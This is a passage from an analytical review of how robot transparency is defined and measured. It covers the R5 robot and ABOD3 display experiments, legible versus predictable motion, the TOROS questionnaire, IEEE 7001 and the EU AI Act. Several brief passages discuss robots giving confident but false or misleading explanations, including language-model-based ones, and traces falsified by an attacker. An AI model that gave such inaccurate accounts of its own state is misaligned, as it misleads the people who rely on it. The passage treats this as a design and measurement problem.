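The debugging argument is the most practical. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) point out in *Improving Robot Transparency* that complex robots in complex surroundings don't behave the same way twice. An engineer may therefore be unable to reproduce a fault by running the robot again, but a recorded trace would show what the robot selected and what its sensors reported. This is a good reason to build the mechanism, but not to show its output to users such as nurses.

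### How one robot exposes its decisions

The same team tested the idea on R5, a cheap robot on tracks that searches a space for people. R5 follows a reactive plan, which means it repeatedly checks its sensors against a list of priorities instead of working out a long sequence of actions in advance.

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016), in *What Does the Robot Think?*, describe the plan as a hierarchy. Drives are at the top. They are the robot's possible goals, and each has a priority and a condition that activates it. The next level contains competences, which choose among steps to suit the situation, and action patterns, which are fixed sequences. Single actions, such as turning left, are at the bottom. R5 has six drives, listed here from highest priority to lowest.

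| Drive | When it becomes active | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Enough time has passed and R5 is near an obstacle | Shuts down for a while to save battery |
| Protect motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving so look | R5 is moving without scanning ahead | Scans for obstacles |
| Detect human | R5 senses heat near an obstacle, some distance from the last person it found | Moves and flashes lights to get the person to move |
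| Emergency avoid | An obstacle is very close | Reverses and turns |
| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Explores, adjusting its speed near obstacles |

Suppose R5 is roaming and senses heat near an obstacle. "Detect human" outranks "roam", so R5 stops exploring and starts flashing its lights. If its motors jam, "protect motors" interrupts the flashing. The priority of "sleep" starts low and rises steadily until R5 rests. R5 sleeps only next to an obstacle, because people could trip over it in the middle of the floor.

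Instinct, the program that runs R5's plan, reports whether each element of the plan is running, has succeeded, has failed or has hit an error. It also reports what the sensors detect. R5 sends these reports over wifi to a server, which stores them. Another program, ABOD3, draws the plan as a tree. Each element lights up when Instinct calls it and then gradually fades, so a viewer can see what R5 has just done. ABOD3 can also replay the stored reports alongside a video.

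In an article for the World Economic Forum (2016), Wortham argues for building transparency into a robot's low-level code "so it has to tell it like it is". This is an advantage over constructing an explanation afterwards, because the program that selects R5's actions also reports them, so no second program has to infer why R5 acted. A faulty sensor can still make the trace wrong about the world, but an engineer could spot the fault by comparing the trace with a video.

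### What observers understood

Wortham and colleagues tested whether untrained people could use the trace. In an online experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 moving around a pen and interacting with a researcher. For about half, the video also included ABOD3, showing mainly the six drives. In a second experiment, 55 adults watched R5 in person at a science centre in Bristol. A large screen beside the pen showed ABOD3 at some times and was off at others.

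Participants described in their own words what R5 was doing, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing. Each answer earned 0, 1 or 2 points, and the total measured mental-model accuracy, meaning how closely a person's idea of the robot matched its actual drives and behaviour. The person who marked the online answers did not know which participants had seen ABOD3.

| | Video only | Video with ABOD3 | In person, screen off | In person, with ABOD3 |
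|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Mental-model accuracy (out of 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood R5's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Thought R5 was "thinking" | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

ABOD3 nearly doubled accuracy in both experiments, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. The published averages imply a gap of about 0.86 standard deviations in the video experiment, larger than the 0.53 given in the 2016 report. But the people who saw ABOD3 in the video were hardly more likely to say they understood R5's objective, so asking people whether they understand a robot is a poor substitute for testing them.

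The low scores without ABOD3 show that people can misunderstand a robot that isn't deceiving them, which is the premise missing from the argument about deception. R5 doesn't pretend to be anything other than a machine, but people who saw only its behaviour formed poor mental models of what it was doing.

It is less clear why ABOD3 helped. Its labels were legible, and one of them was "Detect Human", so participants could have read part of R5's task off the screen. A printed list of the six drives might have worked as well. Real-time information distinguishes the definition from a requirement to supply a manual, but neither experiment compared the live display with a manual or a still picture of the plan. Participants also could not request information, and they were not asked to predict what R5 would do next.

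Even with ABOD3, many people misunderstood the robot, R5. Participants with science or engineering degrees suggested that it was building a 3D map or aiming for a black spot in a picture. One thought it might be about to throw something into a bucket.

Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, which also includes larger online samples, reports that no experiment achieved a mental-model accuracy above 59%. The best score at the science centre, 3.52 out of 6, is also 59%. The true figure for that experiment may be lower, because the paper gives the scale as 0 to 6 but also reports a fourth question, about why R5 sometimes stopped. With four questions the maximum would be 8, and 3.52 would be 44%.

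The definition requires information that people can understand but doesn't specify how well they must understand it, so it doesn't settle whether a robot is transparent if, for example, the average observer scores 59%. The score also depends on the questions. Observers might score much higher if they were asked only whether R5 was looking for people.

### A robot that talks to itself

In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers (2017) had a robot announce its choice of behaviour aloud, since a visual display is useless to someone who can't see it. Observers' understanding improved about as much as it had with the display, and the speech had no significant effect on their emotional response.

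Wortham found that hearing a robot talk made people who watched it on video much more confident that they understood it, and suggests that we "might be more easily deceived by talking robots than silent ones". Speech may raise people's confidence more than their understanding. For example, a nurse who hears a delivery robot announce every turn may feel well informed without knowing that it can't detect people on its left.

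When Wortham gave the robot a simple bee-like cover, people found it more likeable and more intelligent, although its behaviour was almost identical. They also understood it better, possibly because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew attention away from the transparency information, which therefore improved their understanding less.

### Too much to read

A reactive planner can call the elements of its plan thousands of times a minute. Theodorou and colleagues acknowledge that exposing all of this to everyone could make a robot unusable, and propose different levels of detail. A developer could follow each action, while a nurse saw only the current drive or a completion bar. A display for a swarm of small robots might show averages for the whole group. Wortham would let users adjust the level of detail according to how well they know the robot's tasks.

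Some evidence supports keeping messages short. *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction* reports an 85-person study of a robot that folded and moved clothes. Short explanations in real time got the highest transparency score, followed by detailed explanations given only when the robot changed its plan. A robot could combine the two by giving brief updates throughout and a fuller account when its plan changes.

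But whoever sets the level of detail also decides what to leave out. If the delivery robot's completion bar stays at 60% for forty seconds, the nurse can see that it has stopped progressing but not that it has decided to wait. With enough simplification, the display shows only progress and no longer exposes decisions. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, see a need for a standardised "bare minimum". That would help, but they don't specify what it should contain.

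### Would a transparent companion be worse company?

Wortham and Theodorou favour transparency but note that it could make a companion robot less useful. They suggest that people value a companion partly because it seems to consider them important and to have interests of its own. If an owner can see that a robot's sole purpose is to keep them company, its attention may mean less to them.

They call this "merely hypothesis" and offer television as a possible counterexample. People know a television has no interests, yet having one in the room can still feel like company. Theodorou and colleagues add the ethical objection that a robot that benefits from hiding its nature exploits its user's feelings and so disregards the EPSRC's principles. Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, find a similar divide between researchers who consider deception essential to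 a robot's usefulness and those who consider it unethical. They also suggest that trying to eliminate deception entirely could be pointless, because people readily become attached to objects.

Rotsidis and colleagues provide some evidence that people can like a transparent robot. In their study, 45 people watched R5 for at least three minutes, about half of them using a phone app that showed the robot's drives next to its image. App users rated R5 as more alive, livelier and friendlier. Of the 20 app users who answered, 17 said they would trust a robot like it in their home, compared with 11 of 20 people without the app.

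Rotsidis and colleagues report the trust result as significant (p = 0.04), but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.08. The paper is also inconsistent about which group used the app, with the method section assigning it to Group 1 and the results treating Group 2 as the app users. The labelling in the results is probably right, since one member of Group 2 wrote that R5 was "trying to detect humans", a phrase close to a label in the robot's plan.

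Rotsidis and colleagues suggest that the app may have reassured people by showing them that R5 had no equipment for recording sound or video. Yet one app user described the robot as "occasionally taking pictures".

None of this shows how transparency would affect a real companion robot. R5 has exposed wires and no designed personality, and participants had only just met it. A better test would follow people who had lived with a companion robot for months. Providing information only on request might reduce the conflict, because owners who preferred not to see how the robot makes decisions wouldn't have to.

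### Who else is looking?

A thief might also use the live trace, asking each robot for its goal to find the one carrying opioids. The delivery robot's sensor records might reveal which patients had been in the corridor. Theodorou and colleagues recognise that hackers may target such data and that companies or governments could use it for profiling.

On security, they reply that "security through obscurity is no security". They argue that a trace could also help people notice an attack, for example one that makes an autonomous weapon target friendly forces. The maxim is sound for a system's design, which should be secure even if attackers know how it works, but some live data needs to stay secret, like the key to a lock. A trace might reveal a strange choice of target if an attacker had altered only the camera's output, but an attacker who controlled the planner could also falsify the trace,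 because it comes from the machine under attack.

To protect privacy, Theodorou and colleagues want developers to secure the robot's data and tell users what data it collects and how it uses them. This would not protect a patient who passes the robot in a corridor, because the patient isn't its user. Boden and colleagues left open whether there should be limits on what is openly available, and *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (2017) tries to resolve conflicts between the EPSRC's principles. A hospital could let pharmacists ask what a robot is carrying but let visitors ask only which way it is going. The robot would then be more transparent to pharmacists than to visitors, and a definition that refers only to "the end user" doesn't settle whether such a robot is transparent enough.

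### Plans that somebody wrote

ABOD3 can explain R5's behaviour because a person designed the plan and named its parts, but those names can mislead. R5's "Detect human" drive relies on a heat sensor, which Wortham and colleagues acknowledge could also respond to an animal. An observer who sees the label light up may conclude that R5 can recognise people, and may feel safe stepping in front of it. The trace would correctly show which drive was active, but the observer would still misjudge what R5 can do. A faithful trace is therefore not enough to satisfy the definition, which requires an accurate interpretation of the robot's capabilities.

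Many robots also contain parts, such as neural networks, that nobody designed in this much detail. A trace can record a network's output but not how the network produced it. Theodorou and colleagues argue that people author artificial intelligence, so it need not be as mysterious as the products of evolution. This argument is good for R5, because somebody wrote its plan, but weaker for a neural network, because nobody chose its weights individually.

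The definition doesn't require a hand-written plan, and robots of other designs could report their goals and progress, but the experiments tested only robots with such plans. There is good reason to believe R5's reports, because they come from the program that selects its actions. Agents without a designed plan, including those built on language models, would need some other way to show that their reports are accurate.

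## Is transparency the same as being legible, predictable and explainable?

A robot can report its decisions faithfully and still leave people with the wrong idea of it, as happened with many of R5's observers. Some researchers therefore define transparency by what an observer can work out. Miller wrote in 2014 that "transparency is essentially the opposite of unpredictability". *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues, 2024) quotes this line alongside several rival definitions, and notes that recent work combines three questions: what the robot is doing, why, and what it will do next. These are usually called legibility, explainability and predictability.

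Research on robot motion defines legibility and predictability more strictly. Under these definitions, a robot sometimes has to be less predictable to be more legible, or less legible to be more predictable.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. They compare this with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, as their friends would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read the page. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives a fuller account.

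In the hospital corridor, the nurse knows that the delivery robot is going to Ward 4, so predictable motion suits the nurse. The visitor doesn't know where the robot is going and so needs legible motion.

Both formulas start from a cost, C, which stands for whatever the observer expects the robot to keep low, such as the distance it travels. The predictability of a path ξ is

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

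The cheapest path is the most predictable, and each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less so.

Legibility needs a model of how the observer guesses the goal. Suppose the robot has moved from its start, S, to a point Q. The probability that the observer gives to a possible goal G is

P(G | S→Q) ∝ exp(V_G(S) − C[S→Q] − V_G(Q)) × P(G)

V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting from the start S to the goal G, C[S→Q] is the cost of the movement so far, and V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from the current position Q to G. P(G) is the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the movement. The sign ∝ means that the results for all possible goals still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Under this formula, a goal seems likely if the robot's movement so far would be an efficient way of getting there.

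The legibility of the whole path is a weighted average of the probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*:

Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | S→ξ(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here ξ(t) is the robot's position at time t, and both integrals cover the whole movement. The weight f(t) is larger early in the movement, so a correct guess counts for more the sooner the observer can make it. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total time.

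### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose a robot is about to pick up the right-hand one of two cups. The cups stand 14 cm apart, and the robot's hand is 25 cm from each. An observer initially thinks the robot is equally likely to reach for either cup and expects its hand to take a short path, with a penalty of 1 for every 5 cm it travels.

The hand could go straight to the right cup, or it could first swing 20 cm out to the right, to a point 15 cm from the right cup and about 26 cm from the left one, and then move in. Halfway along the direct path, the exponent is 5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 0 for the right cup and 5 − 2.5 − 3.19 = −0.69 for the left, so the right cup is twice as likely as the left. At the corner of the bent path, the exponents are −2 and −4.19, so the right cup is about nine times as likely.

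| | Direct path | Bent path |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 cm | 35 cm |
| Cost | 5 | 7 |
| Predictability | 0.0067 | 0.0009 |
| Probability of the right cup after 20% of the path | 55% | 67% |
| After 40% | 62% | 83% |
| After 60% | 72% | 90% |
| Legibility | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The bent path is more legible but about seven times less predictable. The legibility scores assume that the hand moves steadily and takes the same total time on either path. If it moved at the same speed on both, an observer would be 80% sure the hand was reaching for the cup after about 18 cm of the direct path or 12.5 cm of the bent one, but the hand would take 40% longer to reach the cup by the bent path.

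If the two cups were further apart, the direct path would be more legible and the robot would need to exaggerate its motion less. With three cups in a row, the direct path to the middle cup is the most legible, because a bend either way suggests that the robot is reaching for one of the outer cups. Legible motion can also take a robot closer to an obstacle than people expect.

Dragan and Srinivasa show that in a two-goal case like this one, a robot that pursues only legibility can become arbitrarily unpredictable. The formula assumes that observers keep comparing the two cups however oddly the hand moves, but real people may decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. The remedy is to cap the path's cost at some value β. With β = 6 in this example, no path could be longer than 30 cm, which rules out the bent one. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found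 in tests with novices that legibility improved within such a cap, but that beyond it people became less confident that they knew what the robot intended.

### Five people, five expectations

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether the two properties conflict by showing 432 people, recruited online, videos of a reach for one of two objects. The reacher was a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person whose head was out of the frame. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the actual path matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

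The second group did better with the legible paths. On a score that rewarded fast, correct guesses, they averaged 6.75, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing. The first group rated the predictable paths as closer to what they expected, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. That difference appeared for the dot and the human but not for HERB. (The paper gives a p-value of 0.28 for the human, which would not be significant, but this is probably a misprint for 0.028.)

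HERB's result matters most for the definition. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each described a different path for a different reason. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time. The robot therefore had no single C to minimise. Similarly, a hospital robot that meets hundreds of visitors can't be fully predictable to all of them.

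The formulas also cover only where a robot is going. During the delivery robot's forty-second stop, its position doesn't change. Under a cost based on distance, the observer's probabilities don't change either, and the nurse learns nothing about why the robot has stopped.

### Closing the gap between two models

Explanations can supply the reason for an agent's behavior. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti et al., 2017) treats an explanation as a repair to the person's mental model. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli et al., 2019) summarizes this approach as the robot using explanations to bring the person's model of it into line with its own.

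Suppose a nurse thinks the robot can reach the ward in 60 seconds by corridor A or 90 seconds by corridor B. The robot takes B, which looks like a mistake. But the floor in A is wet, and the robot would have to slow down so much that the trip would take 120 seconds. Once it announces "Wet floor in corridor A", the nurse can see that B is quicker.

In terms of costs, an explanation ε is sufficient if

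C(π; M + ε) ≤ C(π′; M + ε) for every alternative plan π′

where π is the robot's plan, M is the person's model, and M + ε is that model after the explanation. The robot may also know that its battery is at 70% and that a lift is busy. If neither fact affects the choice of corridor, it can leave them out even if the nurse is wrong about both.

This test is stricter than asking whether the robot gave a reason. The message "Trolley in the way" explains why the robot didn't drive straight on, but not why it stood still for forty seconds when it could have gone round at once. The nurse's model of the robot doesn't include its rule of waiting before it looks for another path, so the message needs to include that rule.

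To choose the right explanation, however, the robot has to know what the person believes. If it assumes the nurse already knows the waiting rule, it will leave out the fact the nurse needs. Wallkötter and colleagues list how to work out a person's beliefs as an open question, and HERB's five observers show how hard that would be.

Reconciliation also moves the person's model towards the robot's, which may be wrong. In the military simulation, the robot's explanation about the dried-up river made its partner's model match its own, but both models were wrong about the riverbed.

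### What 32 papers had in common

Wallkötter and colleagues looked for common ground among definitions. They searched for papers from 2009 to 2019 on robots and virtual characters that make themselves understood to people, and narrowed 263 results to 32. Twelve of these used a form of "transparency" in the title and nine a form of "explainability", including two that used both. Three used "expressivity", and "understandability", "predictability" and "communicability" appeared in two each. Five used none of these terms. (The list has 33 entries, one more than the stated total.)

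They concluded that all the definitions share three features:

- they concern a capability of the agent or a module of its system
- what the agent reveals is its internal workings, such as its intent, policy or plans
- a human is the target of the explanation

The word "all" is too strong, because the review's own table of definitions includes exceptions. One is about conveying the weight of an object, which isn't part of a robot's internal workings. Another is about making a robot's movements comply with what a person intends, which needn't reveal anything. The three features do describe most of the definitions, but they don't include a requirement that the person end up with a correct understanding, which the definitions usually lack.

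Wallkötter and colleagues define an explainable agent as one that provides information about its inner workings through social cues, such as speech or movement, so that an observer can infer how or why it behaves as it does. This definition covers much of what other researchers call transparency or legibility. They admit that a keyword search can't find everything in a field with such inconsistent vocabulary. The 2013 paper by Dragan and colleagues isn't among the 32 papers in their review, probably because its abstract contains none of the required words "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable".

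The review also shows that researchers rarely checked understanding directly. They measured trust most often, usually with questionnaires, often ones they had written themselves. Nine papers reported that explanations raised trust and none reported that they lowered it, but another eight that looked at trust reported no statistical test. One paper used "accuracy" to mean how well a robot performed after a lesson, while another used it to mean people's own rating of how well they could predict the robot's moves.

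### A questionnaire for transparency

Angelopoulos and colleagues wanted to replace such home-made measures with a standard one, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS). They expected perceived transparency to have four dimensions: explainability, legibility, predictability and "meta-understanding", the person's overall picture of how the robot works. They wrote 16 statements for each dimension, 64 in total, and people rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

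In the first experiment, 322 people saw pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station and rated all 64 statements. The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. They dropped statements that fitted no group well or fitted more than one, which left 31, and then five that nearly duplicated others. The remaining 26 formed three groups instead of four:

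| Factor | Statements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illegibility | 10 | "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me." |
| Explainability | 7 | "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions." |
| Predictability | 9 | "It is easy for me to foresee the robot's future actions." |

In the second experiment, 901 people watched a video of the robot Pepper behaving either more or less transparently, then answered the scale's questions in English, German or Italian. This brought the total to 1,223 participants. The three-factor structure fitted the English and Italian answers well and the German ones less well. The more transparent video raised the overall score by about two standard deviations but raised trust and acceptance by less than one, so the scale measures more than general goodwill towards the robot.

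But the Illegibility and Predictability factors don't match Dragan and Srinivasa's definitions of those terms. The Illegibility statements are about the robot's functioning and objectives in general, and none is about whether its movement reveals its goal. The Predictability statements don't assume that the person knows the goal. Someone who watched the bent reach might work out early which cup the hand was heading for and agree that the robot's next steps were clear. They would then give a high predictability score to motion that Dragan and Srinivasa would call legible but unpredictable.

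The first experiment shows that people don't judge the dimensions separately either. The researchers independently set the robot's explainability, legibility and predictability to high or low. The figures below give the share of variation in each factor that a change accounted for, after excluding the effects of the other changes.

| What the researchers changed | Illegibility score | Explainability score | Predictability score |
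|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Legibility | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Predictability | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Explanations affected people's sense of predictability more than the changes meant to make the robot predictable did. They also affected the Illegibility score more than the changes in legibility did. This may be partly because still pictures show a robot's motion poorly. But a designer who sees a low Predictability score can't conclude that the robot's motion is the problem, since adding a sentence of explanation might raise the score more than changing the motion would.

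### Is "illegibility" only a matter of wording?

*Scientific Reports* accepted the paper in November 2025 and published it with the reviewers' questions and the team's replies. One reviewer pointed out that most of the statements in the Illegibility factor (eight of ten) are worded negatively. People often answer negative statements differently from positive ones, whatever the subject, so the factor might reflect phrasing rather than a separate part of transparency.

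In reply, the team tested a model with one factor for positive statements and one for negative ones, and it fitted badly in all three languages. This is reassuring but not decisive, because that model also groups positive statements about explanations with positive statements about prediction, which could by itself explain the bad fit. A better test would be to reword the negative statements positively and check whether the three factors still appear. The team reports that the three-factor model was simpler and fitted best, but that the four-factor model they had originally expected also fitted acceptably or better.

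The team found that speakers of different languages may use the scale differently, so a hospital in Naples shouldn't compare its average score directly with that of a hospital in Berlin. Participants in the two experiments also saw only pictures or a video. According to the published version, nobody has yet validated the scale with people who meet a robot in person.

Other teams don't seem to have adopted TOROS yet. A 2026 copy of George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, which rates questionnaires used in human-robot interaction research, doesn't include it. The database does list the second version of the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a 20-statement questionnaire in which "transparent" is one of five dimensions. Angelopoulos and colleagues measured trust with 20 statements from some version of that measure and found that it correlated with transparency. If they used the second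 version, as the number suggests, part of the correlation could come from asking about transparency twice.

### Feeling that you understand

The most serious objection to TOROS is that a person can score a robot highly while being wrong about what it is doing. Suppose the delivery robot announces, "I am watching for people on both sides", while dirt covers its left sensor. A nurse who believes this may strongly agree that the robot's explanations are clear and its next steps obvious. The false statement raises the robot's score and makes the nurse more likely to walk past on the left, where the sensor is covered.

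The two experiments would not have caught this, because participants didn't have to predict what the robot would do or explain why it had done something. They answered attention checks and, in the second experiment, a question testing their memory of the video. The team accurately describes the scale as a measure of perceived transparency, but the paper's title and the team's hope that the scale will become a benchmark for how transparent robots are encourage readers to treat it as a measure of actual transparency.

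The experiments with R5 showed that people's confidence that they understand a robot doesn't always match the accuracy of their mental model of it. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* warns that robots using language models may give convincing but misleading explanations, which could score very well.

People may also not notice that transparency is missing. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach (2026) point out that users in tests may not ask for more transparency, even when it would help them use a technology in a more informed way.

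Designers can also make the opposite mistake and build in differences that users don't notice. In *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (Aharony, Krakovski and Edan, 2023), a robot called Gymmy led exercises at three levels of transparency. In a pilot study, 51 students tried all three and couldn't reliably tell them apart, so the researchers dropped the middle level. In such cases, a perceived-transparency score could show that users hadn't noticed the extra information.

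TOROS can show whether people who speak the same language find one version of a robot clearer than another, and roughly which aspects confuse them. This matters to a hospital because staff who find a robot confusing may refuse to use it. TOROS can't show whether people understand the robot, whether its explanations are true, or whether it is safe to rely on.

The legibility test by Dragan and Srinivasa avoids the problem because it has a right answer. A participant who stops the video and names the wrong cup scores zero, however confident they feel. Researchers could do the same for a delivery robot by pausing it at ten points on its route and asking nurses what it will do next and why. In an invented example, a new voice raises the average TOROS score from 4 to 6, but nurses still get only five of the ten answers right. A new screen raises the score only to 4.5, but nurses get eight right.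 A hospital that looked only at the questionnaire would buy the voice, even though nurses understood the robot better with the screen.

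## How do standards and laws define transparency?

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle. The guidelines disagree about what it is. An expert group advising the European Commission divided it into traceability, explainability and communication. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, treats it as a means of understanding and challenging the outcomes of decisions.

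### A standard with levels

Winfield and colleagues describe P7001, the draft of IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems ranging from drones and care robots to chatbots. The standard is meant to let assessors measure and test transparency. IEEE (2022) published the final version in March 2022.

In the draft, transparency means that an autonomous system or its designers pass information to someone with a stake in the system. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and presented in a form and level of detail meaningful to the recipient. Explainability is the part of transparency that non-experts can access.

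The word "honest" rules out false or deceptive information, such as a robot's report that it is monitoring both sides when dirt is covering one of its sensors.

The research definition closest to the P7001 draft is the mechanism for exposing decision making that Theodorou and colleagues proposed. Theodorou and Wortham also co-wrote the P7001 paper, which uses the same phrase, "transparent to inspection". Under the draft, stakeholders should be able to request explanations of the system's status at a given moment or over a period, or of the general principles behind its decisions. The draft also covers the causes of decisions, which were missing from the earlier list of six requests. But it lets designers provide the information in place of the robot, and it doesn't require a live mechanism at every level.

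Five groups of people benefit from the standard: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, because an accident investigator needs different information from a patient. At each level, the assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has a particular property. For robots, the draft's levels for two of the groups are, in brief:

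| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual explains how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recorder captures the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual is an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log with dates and times records sensor inputs, user commands and what the robot's actuators did |
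| 3 | The user can ask "why did you just do that?" | The log follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The user can ask "what would you do if…?" | The log also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also supply tools for visualising the log |

Each level for accident investigators includes all the levels below it. The levels for users are independent, so a manufacturer can provide an interactive guide instead of an ordinary manual. The drafters based level 1 on what they expected of well-designed systems at the time, and wanted designers to go further to meet the higher levels.

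A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a suitable manual alone would qualify a robot. Winfield and colleagues accept this but consider it misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for each group. The draft doesn't specify which level is high enough. That depends on how much harm the system could do, which the manufacturer should establish through an ethical risk assessment.

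### Assessing a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues demonstrate the method on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that connects to the internet. It talks using a chatbot, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes, and can shuffle and crawl. An earlier risk assessment had warned that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared about them, and that hackers might gain access to it. The bear also had no data log, so the transparency assessment assumes that the designers have added one. It gives these levels:

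- **Users, levels 1 and 2.** A manual for parents covers the risks and how to reduce them, and parents and children can use an online visual guide.
- **The public, level 1.** The bear announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on or it wakes from sleep.
- **Certifiers, level 2.** It meets the European safety standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see how the manufacturer validated it.
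- **Accident investigators, level 2.** It has the data log described in the table.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses, level 2.** They can obtain the ethical risk assessment.

The assessment makes some gaps easy to see. Above level 1, the public scale requires information about the data a system collects. The bear doesn't provide this, so a visiting friend might not know that its eyes are cameras. A friend who arrives after the bear wakes up would also miss its announcement.

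The user levels are less informative. The most serious psychological risk is that the child will think the bear cares about them, but the manual explaining this risk is for the parents. The user levels don't measure what children believe, so the bear would keep the same levels even if every child who owned one thought it cared about them.

### Rating the corridor robot

In a second example, closer to the delivery robot, a fictional company called nextVac plans a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes and uses the draft to decide in advance how transparent the robot should be. The company rejects levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot will have only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate.

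Suppose the manufacturer of the delivery robot adopts the same specification. The table shows what each group could then learn about the forty-second stop.

| Group | Level | What they could learn about the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Users (the nurse) | 1 and 2 | The general rule for blocked corridors, if the nurse has read the guide |
| The public (the visitor) | 1 and 2 | That the robot is a machine and is waiting, where its sensors are, and what data it stores |
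| Certifiers | 3 | How a simulated robot behaves at a blocked corridor |
| Accident investigators | 3 | When the robot detected the trolley, decided to wait and decided to go round |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | How the company assessed the risks and managed quality, with an audit trail |

Even with these respectable ratings, the nurse doesn't know why the medication is late, and the visitor doesn't know which side the robot will pass on. Level 3 for users would let someone ask the robot why it had stopped, but the nurse is out of sight on the ward. An unprompted message to the ward, such as "Trolley in the way, waiting", would be more useful, but none of the user levels in the table requires one.

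The nextVac specification also rejects level 4 for accident investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Omitting level 4 is reasonable for the delivery robot too, as long as it always waits forty seconds, since an investigator could find that rule in its specification. If a software update let the robot learn how long to wait, the log would have to include why it waited as long as it did.

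The draft has no scale for the robot's engineer, because it treats designers and builders as people who apply the standard rather than people it is meant to benefit. A hospital technician might count as a user, since nextVac's manual also covers maintenance.

### A list of things to disclose

ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), is a more recent international standard. It defines transparency differently, as "the property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system".

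The standard groups this information under four headings: the system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets. For the delivery robot, the context might include the robot's effect on porters' jobs. Information about the system would include its intended purpose, limitations and logging. Information about a model would include its algorithm and how the developers built the model. The dataset heading covers where the data came from and its known biases.

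This is closest to the research definition based on an agent's analytic foundations. It is more detailed than Lyons's version and also covers performance, including measurements taken while the system is running.

The standard is meant to provide a shared vocabulary, which would help a hospital and a manufacturer that mean different things by "transparent". But its definition requires only that people receive relevant information, not that they understand it. No heading in the standard's table of contents specifically covers explaining an individual decision, such as why the robot waited. The contents also list no scale of levels like the one in IEEE 7001, so the hospital would still have to decide which disclosures to require.

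### What Article 13 requires

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes.

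Some research papers still quote the 2021 draft, which had "users" instead of "deployers". Readers may therefore think the manufacturer must inform the nurse, but the deployer is the hospital. The hospital could receive all the required information without the nurse seeing it, and Article 13 gives the visitor no right to that information.

Article 13's stated purpose resembles Chen and colleagues' definition, in which a transparent display lets an operator follow the agent. But the article requires instructions for use rather than a display, and their mandatory contents are closer to the reliability definition. The instructions must include the system's purpose, the accuracy that deployers can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that might affect that accuracy. They must include information that helps explain the system's output only "where applicable", and details of the training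 data only "when appropriate".

The accuracy requirement is useful because it covers the conditions in which a system does worse, such as fog for a target-spotting aid. The manufacturer must also state which metrics it used, but Article 13 doesn't specify which to use. For the aid that was right 81% of the time, the manufacturer could truthfully report that figure without mentioning that only a third of the aid's alarms were real.

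"Sufficiently transparent" also has no threshold. Article 13 links the right type and degree of transparency to the legal duties of the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) and the deployer. A court or regulator can judge a system against those duties, but a designer can't work out from them how many operators must be able to interpret the output, or how well.

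### When it applies, and to which robots

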